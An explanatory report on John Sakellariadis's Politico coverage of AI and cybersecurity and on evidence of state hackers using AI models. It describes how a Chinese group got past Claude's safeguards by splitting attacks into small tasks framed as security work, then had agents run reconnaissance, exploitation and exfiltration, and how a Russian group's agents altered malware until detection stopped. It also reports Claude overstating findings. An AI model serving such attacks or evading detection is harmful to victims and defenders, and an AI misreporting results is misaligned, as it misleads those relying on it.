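# John Sakellariadis's reporting on AI-enabled cyber threats and state hackers

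## Who John Sakellariadis is and what he reports on

John Sakellariadis is an American journalist who covers cybersecurity and intelligence for Politico, a US news organisation focused on politics and policy. In 2026 he has written about artificial intelligence as a security problem for the American government. AI companies, security researchers and officials still disagree about how much AI helps state hackers, a question that underlies those stories.

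Sakellariadis joined Politico in August 2022. Roush (2022) reported in *Politico hires Sakellariadis to cover cybersecurity*, published on a trade site for business journalists, that Sakellariadis had just finished a year in Athens on a Fulbright research grant, studying cybersecurity in the European Union. Before that, he had written for publications including Slate and The Record, a cybersecurity news site. He holds degrees from Harvard and Columbia. Earlier in August 2022, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had published his report on the rise of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Politico hired him to cover cybersecurity, and he now also covers intelligence and the policy surrounding both.

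### His stories on AI

On 27 January 2026 Sakellariadis reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive government documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The story is about the judgement of an official whose agency defends civilian federal networks, rather than about hackers. Senator Charles Grassley cites it under Sakellariadis's name alone in a letter to CISA. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* attributes the story to four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The documents concerned contracting. The uploads, in the summer of 2025, set off internal security alerts, and the department reviewed whether federal information had been exposed.

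In late April, Sakellariadis wrote with Aaron Mak and Dana Nickel about technology companies' quiet meetings with the White House on AI and cybersecurity. In *Director's note*, a weekly letter to readers of a security briefing, Cilluffo credits all three reporters and highlights the model at the centre of the talks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws.

The third story, published on 20 May, was also co-written. It revealed a task force at US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, to speed up the use of AI models on highly classified systems. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, the story drew on three people familiar with the effort and an internal email from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying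 agency.

That short record leans heavily towards American policy, especially what Washington does with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Nothing traceable to Sakellariadis reveals a Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean group using AI in an attack, or deals with AI in election interference, and no item on those subjects in Politico's cybersecurity newsletter can be traced to him. Other Politico reporters also cover the beat, as the April byline shows, so a reader should check the byline on such a story before crediting him. The views in his stories belong to the officials and executives he quotes.

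The evidence on what foreign hackers do with AI therefore comes mostly from the companies that make the models, government security agencies and other news outlets. Understanding it takes some knowledge of how the hacking works.

### What state-linked groups want and how they get it

State-linked groups are hackers who work for a government, or who investigators judge are acting on its behalf. Much of their work is espionage, such as reading a foreign ministry's email or copying a company's designs. Some groups break into power, water or telephone networks and then do very little, because their aim is to keep access that would let a government cut services in a crisis, or threaten to. Others steal money. North Korean groups in particular steal cryptocurrency, which gives a heavily sanctioned state funds it cannot easily earn through trade. A group's aim matters to any argument about AI, because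 a spy who has to stay hidden for two years will want different things from a model than a thief who needs ten minutes.

Hackers break in in broadly similar ways, whatever their aim. *AI in State-Directed Influence*, from the British research institute BISI, lists the stages of one recent campaign as reconnaissance, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, lateral movement, credential harvesting and data exfiltration. If the target is a ministry, reconnaissance means learning who works there, what its email addresses look like and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. In vulnerability analysis, the hackers examine those machines for a weakness. This is often an old flaw that the ministry never patched, and occasionally a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed.

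In exploitation, the hackers use the weakness to run commands on one machine. A convincing email that gets an employee to type a password into a false login page may get them in more easily. The first machine is rarely the one they want, so they harvest credentials from it (passwords and the digital keys programs use to log in to one another) and use these to move laterally to a second machine, where they look for more. Exfiltration, copying the data out without setting off an alarm, comes near the end. Then somebody has to read it all, in a foreign language, and decide what is worth passing on.

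Much of this work is dull, and that is where hackers first used AI. In *Hacking with AI*, written for the Atlantic Council, Hamin and Scott (2024) sorted the phases of an attack by whether generative AI helped with them. That January, at a conference covered by Fordham Now, Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, had described two early uses. He said hackers were using AI to write better English to their victims, both in phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up access) and in more elaborate approaches, and that less capable hackers were using it to guide their operations.

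By February 2025, Western and Ukrainian officials were warning that Russian hackers also relied on AI to process large volumes of stolen data, according to FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. That November, Google said it had seen Russian military hackers use AI to write scripts for malware (malicious software) aimed at Ukrainian entities, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

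These are separate tasks, and a person carries the result of one over to the next. An AI agent can do some of that work. It is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a sequence of actions with limited human direction. For example, it can scan a network, read the result, and choose and run the next command. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at XBOW, a startup whose AI program hunts for vulnerabilities, said in late 2025 that a model's autonomy varied greatly with the task. CyberScoop, which covered his briefing, added that a single model or agent would typically not be enough for the more complex hacking tasks. Models have improved a good deal since then, so his remarks are more useful as a description of the problem than as a measure of current capabilities.

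The dispute is about uplift, which is how much more attackers achieve with AI than they would have without it. Uplift is hard to observe. State hackers had the upper hand long before they had AI, as Axios pointed out, and China in particular had kept persistent access to American systems. So finding that a group used a chatbot during a break-in doesn't settle much. Researchers would also need to know whether the same people would have got in anyway, and if so how much later and with how many more staff, which hackers don't disclose.

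### How an AI company notices a hacker, and when it cannot

Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini use them as a service, with the model running on machines that the company controls or rents. Each request passes through the company's systems and comes from an account linked to details such as an email address, a payment method or an IP address. The company can log requests and replies. Automated filters search the traffic for signs of abuse, and investigators follow up on what the filters flag. From one suspicious account, investigators can look for others that share a payment card, a server or an oddly worded instruction. They may then close the accounts, warn the victims and publish their findings.

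A threat-intelligence disclosure is a company's account of malicious activity that it detected. Fortune (2025) covered an example that January, a report in which Google described groups associated with China, North Korea, Iran, Russia and more than a dozen other countries using its Gemini chatbot.

The logs also have limits, because a request to test a server for flaws looks much the same whether it comes from a spy or from someone the server's owner hired to test it. Hackers exploit this similarity. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, they split the work into small, separate tasks and presented it to Claude as help with fixing security vulnerabilities, according to Just Security. A single request may not look alarming, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares the requests.

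How much the company can see also depends on how the hacker uses the model. If he asks for a phishing email and copies it out of the chat window, the company has the text but can't tell whether he sent it or whether anyone fell for it. If he runs the model as an agent, the results of its commands go back to the model as input, so the company can follow much of the break-in from its own records. Disclosures are therefore likely to describe automated attacks in more detail than simpler uses of AI, which may well be far more common.

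None of this works when the hacker has no account. Some developers release models for anyone to download, and an attacker can run one on their own machines, where its maker receives no requests and keeps no logs. In July 2026 Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models demand considerable technical expertise and computing resources. That is more reassuring about criminals than about states, since a government's hacking unit can be expected to have both. The count of state-linked groups in company disclosures is therefore best read as a minimum, skewed towards groups that were willing to use an American company's service.

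Evidence can also come from the victim's side. Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team, the government body that handles cyberattacks there, warned of an operation in mid-July 2025 in which Russian hackers had built malware that queried an AI model from inside Ukrainian networks, FDD notes. Ordinary malware follows instructions its makers wrote in advance, but this program sent the model a description of its surroundings and received new instructions. Investigators can discover this by taking the malware apart, regardless of who runs the model. They are much less likely to detect AI that the attacker used beforehand, if it left behind only a well-written email.

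### How investigators decide who did it

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who carried out an operation. Investigators compare a new attack with older ones, looking for code a known group has used before, servers that appeared in an earlier case, and patterns in the hackers' working hours and holidays. They also consider the choice of victims, since a group that breaks into ministries and takes no money is probably not a criminal gang. Governments can also use intercepted communications or human sources, which they seldom publish, and an AI company can use its accounts and logs.

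Each of these clues can mislead, because groups share tools and a careful group can plant evidence that points to someone else. Clumsy English used to give foreign authors away, but AI may be weakening that clue too, since the hackers Joyce described no longer had to write that way. Evidence that ties an attack to a known group also tends to be stronger than evidence that a government ordered it. Investigators therefore grade their confidence. Just Security reports that Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company itself labeled GTG-1002, was behind the campaign it disclosed in November 2025. The phrase conveys how strong Anthropic thinks its evidence is, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to check that evidence.

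### How to read a story with unnamed sources

The unnamed sources in Sakellariadis's stories are also hard for readers to assess. The reporter knows who they are, and editors commonly do too, but the reader gets only a number and a rough description, such as four officials at the Department of Homeland Security or three people familiar with an effort. Four sources are better than one, provided they learned of the matter independently, but a reader usually cannot tell whether they did. The reader also cannot weigh their motives. People who talk to the press about their own agency's chief may be alarmed or may simply want him gone, and their account can be accurate in either case.

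An internal document is firmer evidence, but only for a narrow set of facts. Rudd's email, if authentic, shows that he announced a task force and how he described it to his staff, but not that the task force has since achieved anything.

The surest check on such reporting is what happens after publication. Two days after the ChatGPT story, Pandagle (2026) reported in *CISA Acting Director's ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* that the department had confirmed Gottumukkala received temporary permission to use the program. A central part of the account therefore no longer relied only on anonymous officials. The confirmation also made the episode seem less serious, since he had an exception to the rules, but it did not settle whether these particular documents should have gone into a public chatbot.

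Senator Grassley's letter cites the Politico story in three successive footnotes, and TechRepublic's article relies on the same four officials. Someone who read all three might think the claim has three independent sources, but all three accounts trace back to one reporter's conversations with those officials.

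## His reporting on Washington's response to AI models that can hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, arguing that its ability to find and exploit software flaws made a wide release too dangerous. About 40 organisations got access, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, and Anthropic named only 12 of them. Members of the programme, called Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO*. They could use Mythos to find flaws in their own software and patch them before outsiders had a model as good.

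That head start was never going to last long. Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months, The Decoder reported, and OpenAI soon announced models with similar capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, called Mythos a "step up" over earlier ones, though it specified that the model could exploit systems with weak security, which is a narrower finding than being able to break into anything. (The research group Epoch AI later reviewed how large the advance really was.)

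The US government was badly placed to respond because the Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic. The military wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which in theory bars the military and its contractors from using its products. Other parts of the government wanted Mythos anyway. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported on 17 April that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, would meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had a veto over who joined Glasswing, and that Anthropic wanted to add 70 organisations.

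### The April meetings and the written questions

Sakellariadis's story with Aaron Mak and Dana Nickel was about a closed-door White House meeting on 28 April. Newsquawk's *The White House is to hold a closed-door meeting*, an alert for financial traders based on Politico's reporting, listed policy heads from Microsoft, Red Hat, Amazon, Google, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the banks Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan as due to attend. An automated summary headed *White House huddles with tech firms as Mythos raises cyber stakes* named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as the expected chair. His White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. Both accounts describe the meeting before it took place, so they don't confirm who attended.

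Axios confirmed this a week later in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, which cited two sources who said Cairncross's office had hosted two meetings, one with technology and security companies and another with the industry's trade groups. Besides hearing about the threat, officials were convening companies that week to inform a possible executive action and work out best practices for deploying Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). The sessions included "table reads" of possible guidance. Two sources also said the draft action could give the administration a way to ease its fight with Anthropic.

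The office also sent written questions. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, obtained a list of 11, with a covering email dated 23 April and a deadline of 1 May. Some were simple, such as whether a company used AI to detect and respond to attacks. Others asked how quickly it could find and fix known vulnerabilities, what hindered it, and where existing arrangements for sharing information had gaps. Officials also wanted each company to list the networks, hardware and software it needed to operate, explain how it isolated them, and describe what would happen if an attacker compromised them. Such details would be useful to foreign spies, and Cybersecurity Dive thought companies were unlikely to share them.

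Politico was first to report this outreach, but no confirmed byline connects that story to Sakellariadis. The story quoted the questions in different wording, and Cybersecurity Dive inferred that the White House had sent different versions to different recipients. The email named no recipients, so it is unclear who received which version. Cybersecurity Dive describes the outreach as following the 28 April meeting, although the email predates the meeting by five days. The meeting and the questions were most likely parts of one effort.

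The questions about patching mattered most, because a model that finds thousands of flaws helps a defender only if someone can fix them as fast as it finds them. Each unfixed flaw is an opening for whoever finds it next. On 13 May, House members raised this problem with Cairncross in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026). They wrote that existing public and private processes could not handle vulnerability discovery on this scale, and they asked his office to draw up a plan with industry for coordinating the disclosures. They also wanted trusted defenders to have more access to the tools, under controls.

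In July the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on flaws found by AI systems and coordinate their responses, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The quiet consultations of April had by then become public policy, which supports the decision to report on them.

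### The Cyber Command task force

The task force that Sakellariadis revealed on 20 May, in a story with Maggie Miller and Jacob Wendler, was to span Cyber Command and the NSA, both of which General Rudd leads. Rudd had emailed staff about it around two weeks earlier. A Cyber Command officer would lead it, and the NSA's AI Security Center would provide most of the technical expertise. It would study how the Pentagon could safely use leading AI models across its missions, including on government networks that hold highly classified information.

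A classified network cannot send its secrets to an AI company's machines, so a commercial model has to run on the network itself, and somebody has to check that it will not mishandle what it reads there. The Decoder reports that the task force was to consider models from OpenAI, Google and others. According to Politico, the immediate trigger was the arrival of models that could find vulnerabilities faster than the best human hackers.

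Secondary accounts differ on the sourcing. Besides the internal email, Gizmodo counts two anonymous sources and The Decoder counts three. Both could be right, since reporters often credit one claim to three people and another to two. The only named source was Charles Moore, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy commander of Cyber Command, who called the task force a necessity. His opinion of the plan adds little to the evidence that it existed.

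Moore is also the main source on offensive uses of the models. He told Politico that AI tools were becoming essential for "conducting both defensive and offensive cyber operations faster than our adversaries". Gizmodo's headline described this as a plan to "weaponize" the models, which goes further than the quoted description of the task force's work as safe deployment in all aspects of the Pentagon's missions. The inference is reasonable because Cyber Command's missions include attacking foreign networks, but in the quoted parts of the email, Rudd doesn't explicitly mention such attacks. Anthropic had separately told Politico that it was open to Mythos being used in offensive operations.

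Cyber Command had run an AI task force under an earlier commander, General Timothy Haugh. GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats* lists its three aims as building capabilities for military operations, countering AI threats and helping national security agencies adopt the technology. Haugh spoke of more than 170 generative AI projects, many of them mainly a way for NSA staff to learn. Rudd had been in charge only since March 2026 and was already commissioning outside reviews of how the command might modernise, according to The Record's *Rudd orders Cyber Command reviews as Pentagon presses reform agenda*. The new elements in Politico's story were the urgency and the focus on frontier models and the most secret networks.

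Three weeks earlier, the command's chief AI officer had told Axios that the command intended to test and deploy the strongest models available, regardless of politics or even their country of origin.

### What the NSA was doing with Mythos

Politico said the Pentagon was likely to explore whether the task force would consider Mythos, an awkward question given the ban on Anthropic. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, already had the model. Axios had reported in April, citing two sources, that the agency was using it. One of the sources said it was also being used more widely within the department. It was unclear how the NSA was using Mythos, but most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems.

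A fuller account came in August, in a New York Times article that the Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the defences of the military's own networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials described tests of whether the model could help break into highly protected foreign systems. One recently departed senior official said shutting this work down would have been "unilateral disarmament".

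This is the strongest later support for the offensive reading of the May story, but it comes from unnamed officials and concerns the NSA's experiments, with no mention of Rudd's task force. It also does not show that Mythos has got the NSA into a network it could not otherwise have entered.

Meanwhile, the Air Force wavered on enforcing the ban. In mid-July it told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to stand by. Pentagon officials maintained that they had replaced Claude on nearly all the military systems that had used it. In September a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation.

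The task force's existence is well supported, but as of December 2026 its results are unknown. A Pentagon official told the Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, which is the kind of speed Rudd wanted. The official did not credit the task force or say whether the model was running on classified systems.

### The dispute over Cairncross

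Two days after the Cyber Command story, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly on the risks that Mythos posed to critical infrastructure and the financial system. The two had also disagreed over who was responsible for what. The reporters' account of the tensions came from a senior White House official, another senior US official and two other people familiar with the matter, all unnamed. A further administration official confirmed Bessent's concerns.

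A separate Politico story that month dealt with doubts about Cairncross himself, but it can't be attributed to Sakellariadis without a confirmed byline. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, an essay for the legal and national security site Lawfare, quotes the story's central complaint, that some officials and industry figures worried Cairncross "lacks the expertise to lead" on so technical an issue. Cairncross had never worked in cybersecurity, and he told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in it. His experience was on the "user side", in organisations that hackers had targeted. Several cybersecurity professionals endorsed him, including Chris Inglis, the first person to hold the post, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin.

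Frazier goes further than the reporting when he refers to Cairncross's "reported opposition" to a more aggressive response. Cai and colleagues described a complaint about pace and a dispute over jurisdiction, neither of which necessarily means he opposed such a response. Frazier's argument about the limits of the office is stronger. Congress created it in 2021 with wide duties but few powers, so its influence depends on how close the director is to the president. It has 85 staff and no authority over cyber spending elsewhere in government. A director with a deep technical background would have faced the same limits, and Frazier wants Congress to give the post "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy in law.

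The immediate cause of the friction was an executive order. The day before the planned signing, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* (2026) reported that the order would bring AI companies into existing information-sharing programmes and call for voluntary government testing of frontier models. President Trump pulled it hours before the ceremony on 21 May. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly persuaded him that companies were already cooperating and that the order might slow American firms while their lead over China was narrow. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross had any warning. The Times later described the abandoned draft as requiring a 90-day review, which is hard to reconcile with the voluntary testing Bloomberg described. The proposals changed often, so the two outlets may have been describing different versions.

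After the delay, Trump did issue an order in June. It made CISA, the NSA and the Treasury jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. This gave Bessent's department a formal role in a field that Congress had set up Cairncross's office to coordinate. Bessent had found the administration too slow in May, but in June it imposed the heaviest controls the industry had seen. Its export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively took them off the market, Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted its ban on foreign users two weeks later without public explanation.

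Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* that by August officials had finished a framework for companies to submit models voluntarily before release, and had invited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review it. The White House would not publish the framework. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

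The May stories captured a real struggle over who would lead, but Cairncross kept his job. At a conference in September, he said that AI had exposed long-standing security problems rather than created new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). In a speech on 1 October, he warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

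### What officials feared from foreign hackers

Most of the warnings behind these policies were forecasts. In July US officials worried that bad actors could use the new models to exploit weaknesses in the software that hospitals, banks and energy networks rely on. In April Axios had called it "a matter of when, not if" hackers would get some of Mythos's capabilities. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", an alarming comparison that doesn't describe anything an adversary has done.

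China was the main worry. American experts quoted by the Times said its most advanced models were perhaps six months or less behind those of the United States. Chinese hackers had already broken into American communications, water and power networks during the Biden administration, in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Officials cite those break-ins, which are established, as proof of what China wants and can do by ordinary means. Jen Easterly, who ran CISA at the time, said that what had changed was "the potential for AI to amplify those capabilities". The government's review process does little about this danger because it exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. An executive whose company had been briefed on the policy told the Times that the exemption made no sense because open models could be just as dangerous.

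Claims about what hackers were already doing are fewer and more modest. In April 2025, a year before Mythos, Cynthia Kaiser, a senior FBI cyber official, told the technology site The Register that Chinese government hackers were trying out AI at every stage of an attack. She did not measure how much it helped them. That November, Anthropic gave a detailed case when it disclosed that a Chinese group had used Claude for espionage.

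The most recent official observation comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which said on 24 November 2026 that it was seeing a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across sectors, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The agency described fast, cheap attacks in which hackers hand more of the work to AI agents. Officials in Washington had been predicting this kind of change since April, although criminals could be as responsible as governments for the overall rise in attacks.

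## The case that AI already gives state hackers a real advantage

Most people who think AI already helps state hackers argue that it saves labour, not that it has given them new kinds of attack. Breaking into a network and searching it takes skilled people a long time, and even a large intelligence service has a limited number of them. If a model does the routine work, each operator can go after more targets and recover faster when defenders find something.

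Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, is the fullest statement of this view. It covers cases in which hackers and others abused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. But attackers had AI models do the reconnaissance, tool-building and sorting of stolen data that used to set well-funded operations apart, so they could work faster and against more targets "with fewer resources".

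Sakellariadis does not appear to have written about any of the disclosures behind this argument. In his May story on Cyber Command, the closest match, the retired general Charles Moore made a similar point about speed. But Moore was talking about what American forces needed, so his remark is not evidence about other countries' hackers.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI found in 2024

An early disclosure gave the argument little support. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft announced that, with its partner OpenAI, it had caught hackers from Iran, North Korea, Russia and China using or trying to use the two companies' models, and had disabled their accounts. *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (Bajak, 2024) lists the groups and what they had done.

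Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, used models to research foreign think tanks that study North Korea and to generate text probably meant for phishing. Iran's Revolutionary Guard used them to fix software errors, study how an intruder might avoid detection, and write phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a fake website. Fancy Bear, a unit of Russian military intelligence, used them to look up satellite and radar technologies that may have related to the war in Ukraine. Of the two Chinese groups, Aquatic Panda explored, to a limited extent, how models might help with its technical work, while Maverick Panda seemed to be trying them out as a source of information on sensitive topics and prominent people.

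In early 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had the most direct evidence of how hackers were using AI, and both thought the uplift was small. They could see the requests but had to infer what many of them were for. Microsoft called the activity "early-stage, incremental moves". OpenAI said that GPT-4, its model at the time, offered hackers only limited help beyond what they could already do with public non-AI tools.

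In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described how quickly hackers' use of AI changed. In March 2025 they were still copying and pasting from a chatbot to build malware or phishing messages. Once Anthropic released Claude Code, its tool for programmers, they used it to write scripts faster. By September they had handed most of an espionage campaign over to AI.

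### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the company's full account of GTG-1002, the Chinese group it detected in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Some coverage confuses the two numbers. CyberScoop, for example, reported in its opening paragraph that the hackers breached at least 30 organisations.

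The operators built a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, that divided an attack into tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude and tracked the results. After a person entered a target, Claude surveyed the target's systems, found and tested weaknesses, collected credentials, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It also kept written records so the operators could resume an attack after a break or hand it to a colleague. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting who they were and what the work was for.

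Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and what data to take and keep. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The division of time is better evidence of the advantage than the percentage. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, working out how to exploit it and exploring the system behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while the operator spent five to 20 minutes. Someone who is needed for only ten minutes every few hours can supervise several break-ins at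 once, and the group did attack several targets at the same time. Klein told CyberScoop that the same work would have taken "a team of about 10 folks" without AI. This is the closest the case comes to a measurement of uplift, although it is one company's estimate of a hypothetical.

Anthropic derived the 80 to 90 percent figure from the volume, speed and pattern of requests. The figure covers the attacks once they were under way, but not the preparation. Klein said the hardest part of the operation was building the framework, which people did. Anthropic's shorter summary is less precise, crediting AI with 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". Anthropic corrected that summary a day after publication. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak, when it meant thousands of requests in all, often several per second, which is still far faster than a person could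 type.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings, and it sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The hackers still got into some high-value targets, and Anthropic found signs that they then passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

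Klein told CyberScoop some of the reasons Anthropic is confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets closely matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence, and CyberScoop describes such details as circumstantial. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose, so outsiders cannot judge how much Anthropic's confidence depends on it.

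Security researchers soon complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its claims, but others saw the case as a turning point. The following week, *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, announced "a new era in cyber warfare" for which democracies were dangerously unprepared. Anthropic argued that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially", and that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale.

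### Russian groups

By then Ukraine and Google had each reported Russian hackers using AI in operations against Ukrainian targets. Those reports don't show that AI helped the hackers steal more.

A later Russian case is stronger evidence because Anthropic could follow the operation over many months. The hackers, whom Anthropic labelled GTG-20006, used AI at every stage, from building lists of people they could deceive to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic found that their plans, reconnaissance and live operations covered more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

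The hackers copied mail records from at least eight organisations and exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built, including details of an unannounced product. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

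For this side of the dispute, the most important evidence is how the hackers responded to being caught. Normally a security company that identifies malware can block it everywhere, and its makers have to spend time and money replacing it. This group's AI agents checked whether security products were detecting its tools. When one did, the agents altered the tool and retested it until nothing flagged it. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, who now have to write new detections faster than a machine can evade them. It sensibly adds "at least in theory", because a company watching the attacker's side has only a partial view of how well victims' defences held up.

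Anthropic is also more cautious about attribution here than in the Chinese case, and it does not use the words "high confidence." It calls its finding "consistent with" public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator spoke Russian, and the targets fit Russian state espionage.

The Russian group and the other hackers used Anthropic's smaller or older model families, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its best models, Claude Fable and Mythos (the model that had alarmed Washington in April). If the weaker models were enough to run a campaign like this one, restricting access to the most capable model would not have stopped it.

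### Chinese groups

The GTG-1002 campaign was noisy and ran on the service of an American company, Anthropic, which could watch it. A spy agency would want to avoid both problems. Uren (2026) explained in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* that in August 2026 the security company Bitdefender described a group that seemed to have found a quieter use for AI. The group, which Bitdefender calls SilkParasite, targeted governments across Central Asia, including those of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Bitdefender has medium confidence that the group is linked to China.

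Bitdefender found seven families of remote access tools, which let a hacker control someone else's computer from afar. Five were new to researchers. SilkParasite wrote the tools in different programming languages, installed extra functions only when needed, and regularly changed its servers and file names so that a victim who found one tool would struggle to connect it to the rest. Disciplined hackers have long worked this way, but maintaining so many tools takes a great deal of effort.

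Bitdefender had no access to the group's requests to a model, so the evidence that AI supplied some of that effort comes from the malware itself. The code contained leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, which are typical of AI-assisted programming. Two of the tools also shared an overall design, although they were written in different languages and their code was structured differently. Bitdefender suspects that the group gave an AI model the same specification twice. It concedes that the resemblance is not conclusive, and human programmers could also build two programs from one plan.

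Uren nevertheless considers this the first compelling example of a competent espionage group making AI part of its normal work. He thinks the previous year's Claude campaign looked like an experiment. Publishing a group's tools would once have set it back significantly, he says, but he expects SilkParasite to return fairly soon with new ones. This is a prediction, but the ability to replace exposed tools would suit a patient spy better than speed would, and it resembles what Anthropic saw the Russian group do.

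The third Chinese case may not involve a state. In September Anthropic described GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who probably live in Changsha, Hunan. Two were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and one of the two was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations worldwide. It took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

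The group's research into software flaws is more striking. It set AI agents to look for weaknesses in security and network products around the clock, and one of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic calls them "possible", an important qualification because a model can report a flaw that turns out to be harmless or imaginary. But the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product by testing them in its own lab. A shortage of working exploits and people skilled enough to use them has traditionally limited hacking operations, but this team, which included students, was producing its own exploits.

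Anthropic calls this espionage and says that some of the material the group collected, such as foreign military doctrine, matched the interests of state intelligence. But it does not call the group state-sponsored. It also found that the operators did hands-on break-ins only against victims inside China and left foreign targets to their automated systems, which is odd for hackers serving Beijing. This makes the case weak evidence about the Chinese government, though it is still good evidence of what AI can do for a small team.

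Anthropic argues that criminals and lone activists can now reach capabilities that only governments used to have, and that investigators can no longer take a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. If that is right, governments have lost some of their lead over other attackers, but they have still gained on the people defending networks, which is a serious problem for a ministry trying to keep its email private.

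### The British and American warnings of late 2026

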